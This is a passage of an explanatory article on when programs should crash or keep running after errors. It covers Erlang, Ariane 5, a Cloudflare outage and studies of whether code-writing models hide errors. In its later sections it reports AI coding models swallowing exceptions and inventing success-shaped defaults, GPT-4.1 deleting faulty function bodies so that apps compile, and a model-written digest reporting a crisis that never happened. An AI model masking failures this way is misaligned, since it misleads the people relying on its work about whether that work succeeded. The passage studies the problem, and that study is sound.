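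The switch is also the source of a famous reliability figure, 99.9999999%, or "nine nines". If this refers to availability, it allows about 0.03 seconds of downtime a year. Telephone exchanges of the time typically had less than two hours of downtime in 40 years, or three minutes a year. Armstrong reports that the figure came from a PowerPoint presentation about one major customer's system of 11 nodes (separate running copies of Erlang), and that nobody had documented how it was calculated.

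The nine-nines figure probably wasn't a precise measurement. At nine nines, a system is down for one second in about 32 years, and the AXD301 had been on the market for five. Even if we count the nodes separately, 11 nodes running for five years would be allowed less than two seconds of downtime in their combined 55 years of operation. Most likely, the customer had recorded no outage, or almost none, over some unknown period.

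Armstrong had also hoped to find records of crashes, recoveries and long uninterrupted runs in Ericsson's logs, but engineers had not set up the system to collect them. When he asked the people who used the technology whether it worked, they were amazed by the question. Their confidence and the product's good sales are some evidence that it did. But the AXD301 switch also had duplicate hardware, and no similar switch written in another style was available for comparison. The case for Erlang's method therefore rests more on the reasoning behind it than on the AXD301's reliability figure. Gray's counts of failures at Tandem, though incomplete, are better evidence that restarts work.

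### What a program needs before it can safely crash

The method has four requirements:

- Isolation, so that a crash does not damage the data of whatever keeps running.
- An independent supervisor, which survives the crash and can detect it.
- A known good state from which to restart.
- Work that can safely be repeated.

Erlang and OTP supply the isolation and the supervisor. A Python script that prints the shop's price labels has neither by default. If it crashes at night, the labels aren't printed until a person or another program runs it again. The operating system can provide similar isolation by running the script as its own process, and a service manager can restart it, but somebody has to set this up.

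The programmer must make sure that a restarted process begins in a good state. Armstrong's thesis illustrates this with a small server that stores values under names. He saves the value 1 under the name `a`, then triggers a deliberate division by zero, and the supervisor restarts the server. The server is running again, but when he asks for `a` he gets an error, because the new process started with an empty dictionary.

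Another server in the thesis avoids the loss by running the programmer's function inside a broad catch. If the function raises an exception, the server logs it, tells the client that the request crashed, and continues with the state it had before the request. This works because an Erlang function returns a new state and leaves the old one unchanged. The client never receives an invented answer, so the broad catch doesn't mask the error.

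The AXD301 switch handled state according to how much losing it would matter. Setting up a call took a few milliseconds and used six processes. If the system crashed during setup, the call was lost and the caller's equipment tried again. Once the call was connected, the switch reduced the call's essential data to a record of about one kilobyte, sent a copy to a backup machine and ended the six processes. If the first machine failed, the backup could recreate the processes from the record.

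Retrying a call that never connected is harmless, but retrying other kinds of work can cause harm. Suppose the shop's order process charges a customer's card and crashes before recording the payment. The supervisor restarts the process but does not resend the request it was handling. If the checkout sends the request again, the customer pays twice. A database transaction cannot prevent this, because it can undo a change in the shop's own records but not a charge made by an outside bank. The usual solution is to attach a unique order number to the charge, so the payment company can recognise the repeat and ignore it.

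Code is crash-safe if it still gives correct results after being killed at any point and run again. George Candea and Armando Fox, whose restartable Java components Armstrong cites as similar work, took this idea further with what they called crash-only software. Such a program stops only by crashing and starts only by recovering. The programmer therefore cannot rely on a clean-up step at shutdown to save data or finish a task, and every ordinary start also tests the recovery code.

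Even when all four requirements are met, a restart is useful only if it might change the outcome. Vinoski gives the example of a worker that connects to a remote server during start-up. If the network or the server is down, every restart fails the same way, and the supervisor may quickly reach its restart limit. In the shop's tree, a database outage could stop everything, including `mailer`. Vinoski would let the worker crash only if it needs that particular connection immediately and can do nothing useful without it. Otherwise it should try another server, or start without a connection and keep trying. Meanwhile, `connection` could answer each request with an explicit error, and `lookup` could pass that error on to the checkout.

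Deliberate crashes also make logs harder to read. Vinoski warns that testers who don't know Erlang will report every one as a serious bug, because they cannot tell an intended crash from an unforeseen one.

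## When is it better to keep running after an error?

Erlang's method works only if a crash leaves other processes unharmed and something can restart the work from a good state. Many programs don't meet those conditions. A desktop mail reader usually has no supervisor, and if one malformed message crashes it every time it starts, its owner can't read any mail. Continuing with a slightly wrong result may then be much better than stopping.

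### Discarding bad writes and inventing values

*Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing* (Rinard, Cadar and colleagues, 2004) presents an extreme version of this idea. The researchers built a compiler that makes C programs keep running after memory errors.

A C program might reserve a buffer for 100 characters, but the language does not check that the program stays inside it. Writing a 101st character overwrites whatever comes next in memory, which may crash the program or let an attacker insert their own code. Some earlier compilers added checks to memory accesses and stopped the program when a check failed. Rinard and colleagues kept the checks but let the program continue after a failure. Their compiled code discards any value written outside a buffer and supplies a made-up value when the program reads outside one.

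The made-up values cycle through the small integers, with 0 and 1 appearing most often because programs read those most often. The values vary because programs sometimes use them to decide when to leave a loop. For example, the file manager Midnight Commander has a loop that looks for a slash and sometimes runs past the end of its buffer. If the made-up values never included the character code for a slash, the loop would never end.

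The team tested three versions of five widely used programs with known memory errors: an ordinary version, one that stops at the first memory error, and one that continues running after errors.

| Program | What triggers the known error | Version that stops | Version that continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pine (mail reader) | A sender's name with many special characters | Exits while loading the mailbox | Shortens the name in the message list, but shows it in full when the user opens the message |
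| Apache (web server) | A web address that a rule splits into more than ten parts | Loses one child process, which Apache replaces | Returns the correct page |
| Sendmail (mail transfer) | A specially constructed address | Exits at start-up, because normal operation triggers a memory error too | Rejects the address |
| Midnight Commander | An archive with many links between files | Exits | Shows the links as broken |
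| Mutt (mail reader) | A folder name that becomes too long when converted | Exits before the user sees anything | Reports that the folder does not exist |

All five continuing versions handled later requests. The team ran the continuing version of Apache on its own website for nine months, attacked it periodically and saw nothing abnormal. Apache already replaces crashed child processes, much as an Erlang supervisor would, so the stopping version also stayed available. But when other machines flooded the server with requests that triggered the error, the continuing version handled about 5.7 times as many legitimate requests as the stopping version, because it didn't have to restart processes.

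Rinard and colleagues attribute these results to short "error propagation distances". A server handles one request and then moves to the next, so an error in one seldom affects another. Discarding the bad write preserves this separation. The ordinary C versions also kept running after a bad write, but the write corrupted memory and most of them soon crashed. Isolation is therefore as important for continuing safely as it was for stopping safely in Gray's and Armstrong's work.

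In three of the programs, a later check also caught the damaged result. Sendmail found that the address was too long, the mail server reported to Mutt that the folder did not exist, and Midnight Commander failed to find the linked file. The user got an ordinary error message, though it might give the wrong reason.

The obvious objection is that a programmer may no longer be able to work out such a program's result by reading the source code, because the result may depend on which invented number came next. Rinard and colleagues accept that the program may follow a path its programmer never anticipated, and they regard this as unavoidable in any mechanism that makes programs more resilient. They add that a program without memory errors may also be wrong.

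That reply is true but not very reassuring. Suppose the shop kept its prices in a C array and the lookup read one place past the end. The compiled code would most likely supply 0 or 1, and the checkout would accept either as a price. Like the handwritten `price_or_zero`, the compiled code would replace a failed lookup with a made-up price.

Rinard and colleagues expect the technique to work poorly for numerical programs, where one error can affect most of the calculation. They would also consider banning it during development, because programmers who rely on it might take less care. The compiler can log each memory error, but they acknowledge that hiding errors is one of its main goals. The evidence is fairly limited, because it covers only five programs and the compiler's own developers judged whether the results were acceptable.

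### Two failures caused by stopping

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), it was lost after two working guidance units switched themselves off. These identical units measured the rocket's orientation and movement; one supplied the main computer and the other served as a backup.

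1. A routine for aligning the units before lift-off was still running, although its results no longer had any use.
2. The routine converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Engineers had written the software for Ariane 4. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast, so the number was too large.
3. The conversion raised an exception in the standby unit. The specification required the same response to every exception, so the unit reported a failure, saved the details and shut down its processor.
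4. The active unit ran the same software and shut down about 0.05 seconds later.
5. The active unit had put diagnostic data in its output, and the main computer read this as flight data. It turned the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the air tore the rocket apart.

The engineers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of exception and protected four of them. They left the others unprotected partly to limit the processor's workload, believing the values could never get that high.

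The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board wrote that the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal", and recommended that no sensor ever stop sending its best estimate. But stopping was fatal only because the rocket had no way to recover. The designers had planned for random hardware faults, which a standby unit can cover. This fault was in the software and repeatable, so the standby unit didn't help, just as the Tandem backups didn't help when they halted on the same bug as their primaries. Restarting wouldn't have worked either, because a unit could not easily recalculate the rocket's orientation in flight.

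The units also did not isolate their tasks from one another. If the exception had stopped only the alignment routine, the rest of the unit could have kept measuring. The Board therefore recommended confining exceptions to individual tasks where possible. An Erlang programmer might call this letting the alignment process crash. The accident supports stopping smaller pieces of a program as much as it supports continuing after errors.

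The advice to keep sending a best estimate would have worked on this flight because the exception came from a routine that nobody needed. If the exception had come from the orientation calculation, the estimate might have steered the rocket just as badly. Even then, a doubtful estimate would have been the better choice, because the rocket was certain to be lost without one.

The second failure happened on 18 November 2025 at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites. Visitors to those sites saw error pages for about three hours. Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to a file that its network reloads every few minutes. The file lists "features", the traits a machine-learning model uses to estimate whether a request comes from a person or a bot. It normally lists about 60, but a change to database permissions added duplicates that raised the number above 200.

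Cloudflare's proxy, the program that every request passes through, had reserved memory for only 200 features. In the newest version, written in Rust, the code that loaded the file received an error value and called `unwrap()`, which extracts a successful result but crashes the thread if there is an error. Every request that depended on the bot module failed.

Some customers were still on an older version of the proxy, which received the same bad file but produced no error and gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Customers with rules to block bots would have turned away many real visitors. Those who didn't use the scores noticed nothing. During the outage, Cloudflare's engineers moved two internal services back to the older proxy, which reduced the damage. The silent failure seems to have done less harm than the crash, though it harmed the customers who relied on the scores.

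The crash also revealed less about the bug than Shore's argument for visible failure would suggest. The published error message shows that `unwrap()` was called on an error value but doesn't identify the file. Good and bad versions of the file alternated at first, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and the engineers suspected an attack. They stopped the bad files almost three hours after the first errors.

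Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) concludes that better error handling at either of two points would probably have spared its customers. The code that read the file should have had validated default values to fall back on, and the proxy should have isolated the failure of one module and kept passing traffic. Redundancy didn't help because Cloudflare had sent the same file to its whole network, so the copies failed together, as on Ariane 5. Engineers could recover by installing an earlier version of the file, but they had to do it by hand.

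By spring 2026, Cloudflare had begun releasing most configuration changes gradually and had banned `unwrap()` outside tests and build scripts. If the system can't read a new file, it now uses the last one that worked, an approach the company calls "fail stale". If there is no earlier file, it either lets traffic through or refuses it, whichever its engineers judged less harmful for that product. For bot detection, it lets traffic through.

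The shop could use the same idea for its prices:

```python
def price_or_last_known(product_id):
    try:
        value = price(product_id)
    except OperationalError:
        if product_id not in last_known:
            raise
        return last_known[product_id], "old"
    last_known[product_id] = value
    return value, "current"
```

When the database is unreachable, this function returns the last price it fetched for the product and labels it as old. If it has never fetched one, it passes the exception on. Like `price_with_retry`, it does not catch the exception from a misspelt query. The function keeps running after an error without hiding it, because the label lets the caller decide whether to use the old price.

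### What mishandled errors cost

Two accidents can't show how often programs stop too readily or continue when they should stop. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) studied a random sample of 198 severe failures reported by users of Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, MapReduce and Redis, which are widely used systems that store or process data across many machines.

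Of the 198 failures, 48 were catastrophic, meaning they affected all or most users. In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software signalled a non-fatal error and then handled it badly. Bad handling caused only 25% of the other failures. In a 2015 summary, Yuan and colleagues classify the catastrophic failures by the mistake in the error handler.

| Mistake in the error handler | Share of catastrophic failures |
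|---|---|
| Ignored the error, or only logged it | 25% |
| Shut down the whole cluster from a broad catch | 8% |
| Contained an unfinished "TODO" | 2% |
| Made another mistake that any test of the handler would have exposed | 23% |
| Made a more complex mistake | 34% |
| None (the failure had another cause) | 8% |

Broad catches can cause crashes as well as hide errors. The 8% of handlers that shut down a cluster from a broad catch did so for errors that didn't warrant it. In HDFS, for example, a storage process was supposed to exit if its software version was wrong. But the programmer had put the exit command in a catch that also caught other errors, so a glitch in the central server shut down every storage process.

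Some handlers without a broad catch also stopped too readily. In one HBase failure, the central server tried to delete a record it had already deleted, and the resulting exception took down the whole cluster. The table includes this case in the 23%, so the true share of handlers that stopped too readily is above 8%.

Yuan and colleagues also built a tool, Aspirator, that searches code for the three simplest mistakes. It found 121 new bugs in nine systems. Of these, 101 were ignored errors, and only four were handlers that caught too broad a range of exceptions and shut the program down. One of the bugs was an empty handler in HBase with the comment "Will never happen". The exception could happen if a timestamp overflowed, and ignoring it could have lost data. In another case, HBase logged its failure to release a lock and carried on, which could leave every server that needed the table waiting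 forever. The developers fixed that bug by making the affected server clean up and stop.

Ignored errors outnumbered shutdowns caused by a broad catch by about 3 to 1 among the catastrophic failures, but by 25 to 1 among Aspirator's bugs. This suggests that programmers ignore errors far more often than they stop a cluster unnecessarily, but that an unnecessary stop is more likely to be catastrophic than an ignored error. The comparison is rough because the two sets of bugs come from different collections of code.

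The study probably undercounts the harm from silent errors. Only one of the 44 failures that produced incorrect results was catastrophic, compared with 17 of the 74 unexpected terminations. But a catastrophe in the study usually meant that most users lost access or data, and a wrong answer rarely causes either. Users also can't report wrong answers they haven't noticed. The sample doesn't include errors that software handled correctly, so we can't use it to estimate what fraction of ignored errors do any harm.

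Cassandra had the fewest faulty handlers for its size, and two of its 40 sampled failures were catastrophic, compared with 21 of 41 for HBase. Its developers mostly pass exceptions up to top-level functions and handle them there. This is some evidence for letting exceptions propagate, though Cassandra may also have had fewer catastrophic failures because it has no central server whose failure could stop everything else.

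*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) is a better source on silent errors because Wu set out to collect them. The study describes 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system running on one Mac. The system had about 40 scheduled jobs, many of which used language models to write digests and send them to its owner. In every incident, the system was failing while its automated checks reported no problem. Wu sorts the incidents into five classes.

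| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The operating environment behaves unexpectedly | 1 | An old version of the Mac's command shell disabled a monitoring script's alarm |
| The code makes a false assumption | 4 | A function looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without its filter for five days |
| A layer swallows an error or removes its cause | 5 | Three layers reduced an exhausted quota to "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
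| The system turns an error into plausible false output | 4 | A digest announced a crisis at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models |
| Somebody omits a step, or a diagnostic tool fails | 8 | Backups failed for 60 days while the Mac blocked the tools for investigating them |

A malformed character caused a request to fail, and a script saved the error message in place of the notes a language model was supposed to read. The model had instructions to look for trends, so it wrote a confident analysis of a Hugging Face platform crisis that never happened. Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible". A fluent false report may not look odd to a reader, whereas a default price of 0 at least would.

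Masking an error can disable a safety measure, as happened in one incident in the third class. An automated tool added a line to eight scripts but left out the import that the line needed, so each script raised an exception. A guard, designed to let work proceed when a check breaks, caught the exception and skipped the new validation in all eight scripts, and every test still passed.

A person reading the system's output discovered about 70% of the silent failures. The 4,286 unit tests found almost none, partly because a failure caught by a test would not have qualified for the study. The failures stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days, and Wu found that detecting one took 10 to 100 times as long as repairing it.

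Stopping did not always make a failure visible either. One faulty retry function stopped about twenty scripts halfway through, and nothing reported it. The scripts met only half of Gray's definition of fail-fast, which requires a component to report a failure as well as stop.

Wu's percentages may not apply elsewhere, because they come from one system with an unusually attentive owner. Wu and Claude, the AI model that helped build the system, classified the incidents without an independent check. The study also left out obvious crashes, so it can't show whether silent failures did more harm than crashes. It does show that silent failures can persist for weeks in a heavily tested system.

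### Choosing between stopping and continuing

A program can choose how to respond only to errors that it detects, and stopping makes sense only if false alarms are reasonably rare.

Whether a program should keep running after it detects an error also depends on how far the damage can spread. If a process may have corrupted data that others will use, continuing is dangerous, and the program should stop the smallest part that contains all the damage. That part might be one request in the shop, and it was the alignment routine on Ariane 5.

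Stopping makes more sense when the fault is transient and restarting is quick, as was often the case at Tandem. If the fault will recur, recovery needs different code or data, such as an older configuration file. If restarting is slow or impossible, even a poor way of continuing may be the best option left.

Finally, the choice depends on whether a wrong result would be worse than no result. This can differ between parts of the same program, as in the shop example.

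| Situation | Cost of a wrong result | Cost of no result | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checkout can't reach the database | The shop charges the wrong amount | The customer has to try again | Retry briefly, then end the request with an error |
| A product page can't reach the database | The customer sees an outdated price | The customer can't see a price | Show the last known price and mark it as old |
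| The label script finds one product missing | A shelf has a wrong label | A shelf has no label | Skip that label, print the rest and report the omission |
| A query has a misspelt table name | Every price may be wrong | The shop can't sell until somebody fixes it | Stop the lookup and return to the last working version |

The `price` function can't take these consequences into account, because it has no information about whether it was called for a checkout or a product page. If it raises an exception, its caller receives notice of the failure and can still continue.

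## Do code-writing models hide errors?

Programmers complain that language models too often write functions like `price_or_zero`. Karpathy's post about this on 9 October 2025 drew almost 7,000 likes. He followed it with a picture of a division function full of precautions, and readers joked about its message, "Division succeeded without known trauma". One person replied that all the recent major models inject fake values so that a function can never fail. Another had seen earlier models swallow many exceptions but was happy with Claude Sonnet 4.5's defensive code.

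A broad catch like the one in `price_or_zero` is the most obvious form of the habit. Needless checks and invented defaults can do the same thing without any error handler:

```python
def order_total(order):
    total = 0
    for item in getattr(order, "items", []):
        total += item.get("price", 0) * item.get("quantity", 1)
    return total
```

Here `getattr` returns the order's list of items, or an empty list if the order has no such attribute. The two calls to `get` supply a price of 0 and a quantity of 1 when an item lacks them. But every order in the shop should have items, and every item should have a price. The simpler expressions `order.items` and `item["price"]` would work just as well for such orders, and would raise an exception if a bug left either one missing. If a programmer renames `items` to `lines` elsewhere in the program, the simpler code stops at once, while this function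 returns a total of 0 for every order.

People also write code that hides errors, as Yuan and colleagues found long before coding agents existed. To support the complaint about models, we need evidence that they hide errors more often than people do.

### How AIRA looks for hidden errors

William Parris built *AIRA* after noticing silent exception handlers in code that AI tools had written for his own projects. He proposes that training causes this habit, but he measured only how common it is. *AIRA* is based on "failure truthfulness", which a system has if its outputs accurately show whether it has succeeded or failed internally. Code can give correct results whenever nothing goes wrong and still lack this property. Of `price` and `price_or_zero`, only `price` has it.

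The framework has 15 checks, which fall roughly into six groups.

| What the checks look for | Checks | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Code that reports success after a critical failure, loses audit records silently, swallows exceptions or continues after a failed start-up | 4 | The order process fails to save an order but tells the customer it went through |
| Scattered fallbacks, a `None` that could mean either "absent" or "failed", and degraded output without a warning | 3 | A product page shows an old price without marking it as old |
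| Flags or development settings that turn off safeguards | 2 | A test setting skips the payment check |
| Background tasks that nothing supervises, and repeated writes without protection against duplicates | 2 | A retry charges a card twice |
| Decisions that depend on random settings, and tests that neglect failures | 2 | The tests cover a successful checkout but not a lost connection |
| Duplicate logic that has diverged, and output that nobody can trace to its source | 2 | The checkout and the invoice calculate discounts differently |

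A scanner uses fixed rules to run the first 13 checks on Python, JavaScript and TypeScript code. The last two need a human reviewer. The scanner also rates each finding as high, medium or low severity, based mostly on which check failed. For example, reporting success after a failure is always high, an ambiguous `None` is always medium and a scattered fallback is always low, but swallowed exceptions can receive different ratings.

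### Comparing AI and human files

Parris ran two comparisons on public code. The AI-written files came from AIDev, a dataset of pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that coding agents submitted on GitHub.

The pilot compared 300 of these files with 300 human-written files from projects that had received no changes since the start of 2022, before coding agents were in use. Each group had 100 files in each language. The human-written files came from only 21 projects, while the AI files came from 126.

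Parris then collected a new human sample from GitHub pull requests, leaving out any that showed signs of AI involvement. He matched the files by language and size and took at most four from any project, which left 955 files in each group.

| High-severity findings per file | Pilot, AI | Pilot, human | Matched, AI | Matched, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 0.540 | 0.170 | 0.682 | 0.367 |
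| Python | 0.110 | 0.120 | 0.293 | 0.129 |
| TypeScript | 0.150 | 0.320 | 0.319 | 0.224 |
| All files | 0.267 | 0.203 | 0.435 | 0.242 |

The pilot weakly supported the complaint. AI files had 19 more high-severity findings than human files, or about 1.3 times as many, but the whole difference came from JavaScript. The two groups were roughly equal in Python, and the human files did worse in TypeScript. One human TypeScript file had 22 of the high-severity findings, and without it the overall ratio would have been about 2. Across all severities, the human files had 279 findings and the AI files had 252.

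The matched comparison is stronger. The AI files had 1.8 times as many high-severity findings as the human files, and they had more in each of the three languages. Across all severities, the AI files had 1,196 findings and the human files had 914, a ratio of 1.3.

| Selected checks in the matched comparison | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Swallowed exceptions | 263 | 185 |
| Safeguards relaxed in some environments | 23 | 13 |
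| Unsupervised background tasks | 80 | 96 |
| Degraded output without a warning | 43 | 45 |
| Scattered fallbacks | 33 | 35 |
| Ambiguous return values | 30 | 32 |

The near-ties in the last three rows are evidence against the broadest version of the complaint. If models generally invented plausible values more often than people do, we'd expect the two to differ in fallbacks and unmarked degraded output. Instead, the clearest difference is in swallowed exceptions, where the ratio is 1.4. Parris also concludes that the pattern is real but varies by check and by language.

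These counts don't fully explain the ratio of 1.8. The AI files had 184 more high-severity findings than the human files, but only 78 more findings of swallowed exceptions and 10 more of relaxed safeguards. The other four checks in the table never produce high-severity findings. The rest of the gap must come from checks that aren't in the table, or from the scanner rating swallowed exceptions as more severe in the AI files than in the human files.

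### Weaknesses in the comparison

Parris proposed the hypothesis, chose checks to match it, wrote the scanner and ran the comparisons himself. Fixed rules stop him from judging individual AI files more harshly, but his choice of rules and severity ratings could still favour his hypothesis. He acknowledges that the severity ratings are heuristic and that some flagged code is fine in context. For example, a checkout might need a broad catch so that it can show the customer an apology after any exception.

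Repository records also don't always show who wrote the code. People may have written much of a file before an agent submitted a change to it, and a programmer may have pasted code from a chatbot into one of the "human" files. Both errors make the groups look more alike, so the real difference could be larger than the measured one.

Differences between projects could bias the result in either direction, because Parris did not match files by what the software does. A web server that calls many outside services, for example, has more occasions to catch exceptions than a mathematics library. The choice of sample also affects the rate, which for AI-written Python was 0.11 in the pilot and 0.29 in the matched comparison, although both samples came from AIDev.

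Pooling the agents may hide large differences between them. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, studied 37,623 pull requests from AIDev by five agents and by people. Projects later reversed 6.1% of the merged changes by OpenAI's Codex, compared with 11.5% for people and 14.5% for the agent Devin. Kraishan did not count error handlers, but if agents differ as much in how many they write, the average for "AI code" depends heavily on which agents are in the sample. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so they all predate Karpathy's complaint.

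### Other counts of error handling

Broad catches are common in AI-written code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) analysed 302,579 AI-authored commits (saved sets of changes) and found 41,374 broad catches, 8.5% of all the problems it detected. But only 9.1% of the commits introduced a problem of any kind, so at least 90% added no broad catch that the analysis could detect. Not every broad catch hides an error. Without a count for human commits, the figures also can't show that AI-written code is worse than human code.

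Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) directly compared human and model code in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* and came closer to the opposite conclusion. They took 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C from public projects, and had three models write a version of each from its signature (its name and inputs) and its written description. This design avoids a problem with *AIRA*, which compared different kinds of software.

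The models' functions were about half as long as the human-written ones. Improta and colleagues attribute this partly to missing error handling, edge cases and input checks, and they want model developers to reward defensive programming. Their explanation is plausible, but they measured length and branching and did not count error handlers.

In the Java results, the analysis flagged about 10,000 broad catches in the human-written functions, making them one of the five most common problems in that code. They weren't among the top five for any model, so no model can have had more than about 9,000. However, the human functions were nearly twice as long, so the rate per line may have been similar. DeepSeek-Coder also had about 14,000 findings for printing an exception's details to the screen, which programmers typically do in a handler that then lets the program continue. The Java results therefore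 don't show that these models hid errors less often than people did.

The age of the models limits this evidence more than the method does. Improta and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo for Python and Java, a small open OpenAI model for C, and DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder for all three languages. They also tried Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, on 600 tasks chosen because older models had done badly on them. Its Python functions were 99% as long as the human versions, its Java functions 95% and its C functions 79%. Its code had 933 defects in total, and the human code had 947. So missing code is probably much less of a problem in newer models. But the totals don't separate error-handling defects from others, so Opus 4.8 could still swallow exceptions more or less often than people do.

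If an agent writes a bad error handler, its tests will often miss it. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,882 pull requests by coding agents and found that tests missed error-handling code more consistently than any other part. They failed to cover up to 86% of it in Java and 81% in Python. The study covered only agents, so people may be no better at testing their handlers.

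Based on these studies, the coding agents of early 2025 probably swallowed exceptions somewhat more often than human programmers. The best estimate, from the matched comparison, is about 1.4 times as often, though this comes from one scanner and one pair of samples. Models from late 2025 onwards could be better or worse, and Improta and colleagues' test of Opus 4.8 doesn't show which.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic advise

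Two leading AI companies address error hiding in their instructions to users. OpenAI's *Model guidance* recommends a standard prompt for its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex, which began as the default prompt for the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The prompt forbids broad catches, silent defaults and "success-shaped fallbacks", and tells the model to pass errors on or make them visible. It also forbids returning early on invalid input without a log entry or notification. `price_or_zero` breaks all of these rules except the last.

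Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 tend to overengineer by creating extra files and adding unnecessary abstractions and flexibility that nobody requested. Its description of the problem doesn't mention error handling, but its suggested prompt tells the model not to add error handling, fallbacks or validation "for scenarios that can't happen", and to check data only where it enters from users or outside services. This closely resembles Armstrong's rule for Erlang programs.

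The two companies are trying to prevent different mistakes. Anthropic's advice would rule out the needless defaults in `order_total`, since every order has items. It would not clearly rule out `price_or_zero`, because a database can fail. OpenAI's prompt would rule out `price_or_zero` but allow a pointless handler for an impossible error, as long as it reported the error.

Both companies thought these instructions worth including in their guidance, which gives Karpathy's complaint some support from people who can study the models closely. The guidance doesn't show how often the models hide errors, with or without the instructions. OpenAI used internal tests to tune its whole prompt but has not published the effect of the lines about errors. Anthropic tells users to treat advice that names a model as measured on that model, and to recheck it before applying it to another. Its warning about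 Opus 4.5 and 4.6 is therefore not evidence about newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

### Research that asks for more error handling

Some researchers think the main defect is too little exception handling. *CATCHALL* (Tao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps models write exception handlers for Android apps. It gives the model information about which exceptions each library function tends to raise, how the surrounding functions call one another, and how other projects have handled similar cases.

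CatchAll was tested on 100 pieces of code from four apps, using unit tests that trigger the relevant exception. Given only the code, GPT-4o wrote handlers that passed in 13% of cases, and DeepSeek-V3 in 10%. With CatchAll, the figures rose to 29% and 26%. In a larger set of examples, GPT-4o on its own named the right type of exception only 39% of the time. These older models often wrote the wrong handler even when they had the information that the code needed one.

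"Wrong" here depends on what the researchers wanted, though. Tao and colleagues criticise a competing method for only re-raising the exception, which they don't regard as meaningful recovery. The example pattern in their own prompt logs the exception and then sets the variable to a default value, which is what `price_or_zero` does, apart from the logging. This may be sensible in a phone app, where an unhandled exception can close the app during use and a blank label does little harm, but it would be a bad pattern for a checkout.

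Every example in the benchmark also came from code where a human programmer had already written a handler. The results therefore show how well models write handlers on request, but not whether they add them where they aren't needed.

In *APPFORGE*, Ran, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked models to write 101 complete Android apps from descriptions. An automated system compiled each app, tested its features and then tried unusual inputs to see whether it crashed. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting did best. After it had a chance to fix its compile errors, 83 of its apps compiled, and 26 of those crashed. Only 19 of the 101 apps passed all their feature tests.

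GPT-4.1 often responded to compile errors by deleting the body of the faulty function instead of repairing it, which resembles masking. The share of its apps that compiled rose from 7% to 74%, but the share that passed every test stayed at 1%. Of the apps that compiled, 95% then crashed.

All the crashes came from lower-level code beneath the Java layer, and none from an unhandled Java exception. Ran and colleagues therefore praise the models' exception handling and conclude that the Java code was generally robust, but code that swallowed every Java exception would produce the same result. GPT-5's apps failed about 70% of the feature tests. Some of those failures may have been silent errors and others may have been features that GPT-5 never built properly, but the published figures don't show how many were of each kind.

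One of their examples of good defensive programming illustrates the problem. In an app that manages other apps, GPT-5 wrote a function to open the phone's information page for the app the user selected. If that page can't be opened, the function tries the managing app's own information page, and if that fails too, it displays "Unable to open Application Info". The second attempt will usually fail for the same reason as the first, so most users would still see the message. But if it succeeded, the user would see details of the wrong app with no warning. Showing the message after the first failure would have been simpler and more accurate.

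## Does model-written code survive a crash and restart?

If models stopped hiding errors, their code would crash more often, and a crash does little good unless somebody can safely run the code again. The shop's `price` function is safe to repeat because it only reads from the database, but a function that writes can stop halfway through a set of changes. In *Safe by Accident*, Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar (2026) crashed 9,100 model-written solutions just before their writes, ran them again and checked the data.

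### A refund that pays once or twice

One of their examples is a refund function that a model wrote for an online shop. This simplified version has the same weakness:

```python
def refund(conn, order_id):
    customer, total, status = conn.execute(
        "SELECT customer_id, total, status FROM orders WHERE id = ?",
        (order_id,)).fetchone()
    if status == "refunded":
        return
    conn.execute("UPDATE customers SET credit = credit + ? WHERE id = ?",
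                 (total, customer))
    # the server restarts here
    conn.execute("UPDATE orders SET status = 'refunded' WHERE id = ?",
                 (order_id,))
    conn.commit()
```

The function gives the customer credit, marks the order as refunded and calls `commit()` to save both changes. Suppose the order cost $50 and the server restarts between the two updates. An operator notices the failed job and runs it again.

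The result depends on the connection's transaction mode, which is not set in the function. By default, Python's `sqlite3` library, which connects programs to the SQLite database, opens a transaction before the first write and keeps it open until `commit()`. In autocommit mode, the database saves each statement immediately unless the code opens a transaction itself.

| Moment | Default mode | Autocommit mode |
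|---|---|---|
| Before the refund | Credit $0, order paid | Credit $0, order paid |
| After the first update | Credit $50, not yet saved | Credit $50, saved |
| After the crash | Credit $0, order paid | Credit $50, order paid |
| After the second run | Credit $50, order refunded | Credit $100, order refunded |

The check at the top of the function doesn't help, because the order still has the status "paid" when the second run begins. That status is correct in the default mode, where the crash discarded the credit. In autocommit mode the credit survived, so the customer gets it twice. Swapping the two updates would make the customer lose money instead, because the crash would leave the order marked as refunded with no credit, and the second run would return without paying. Adding `conn.execute("BEGIN")` before the first update fixes the problem by putting both writes in one transaction in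 either mode.

Both modes are common. The web framework Django uses autocommit by default, while psycopg, a popular PostgreSQL library, opens transactions automatically. The function receives its connection from the caller, so it can't assume either mode. Mahmud and colleagues call code like this "safe by accident", because it would pass a crash test in the default mode.

### Results of the crash tests

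The researchers wrote 24 requests that a developer might give a coding assistant, such as placing an order, importing customers or sending queued emails. They gave each request to ten models. Six were code models that they ran on their own hardware (the local models). The other four, including Claude Sonnet 5, were general-purpose models, mostly larger and newer, that they reached over the internet (the hosted models). Each model answered each version of a request ten times.

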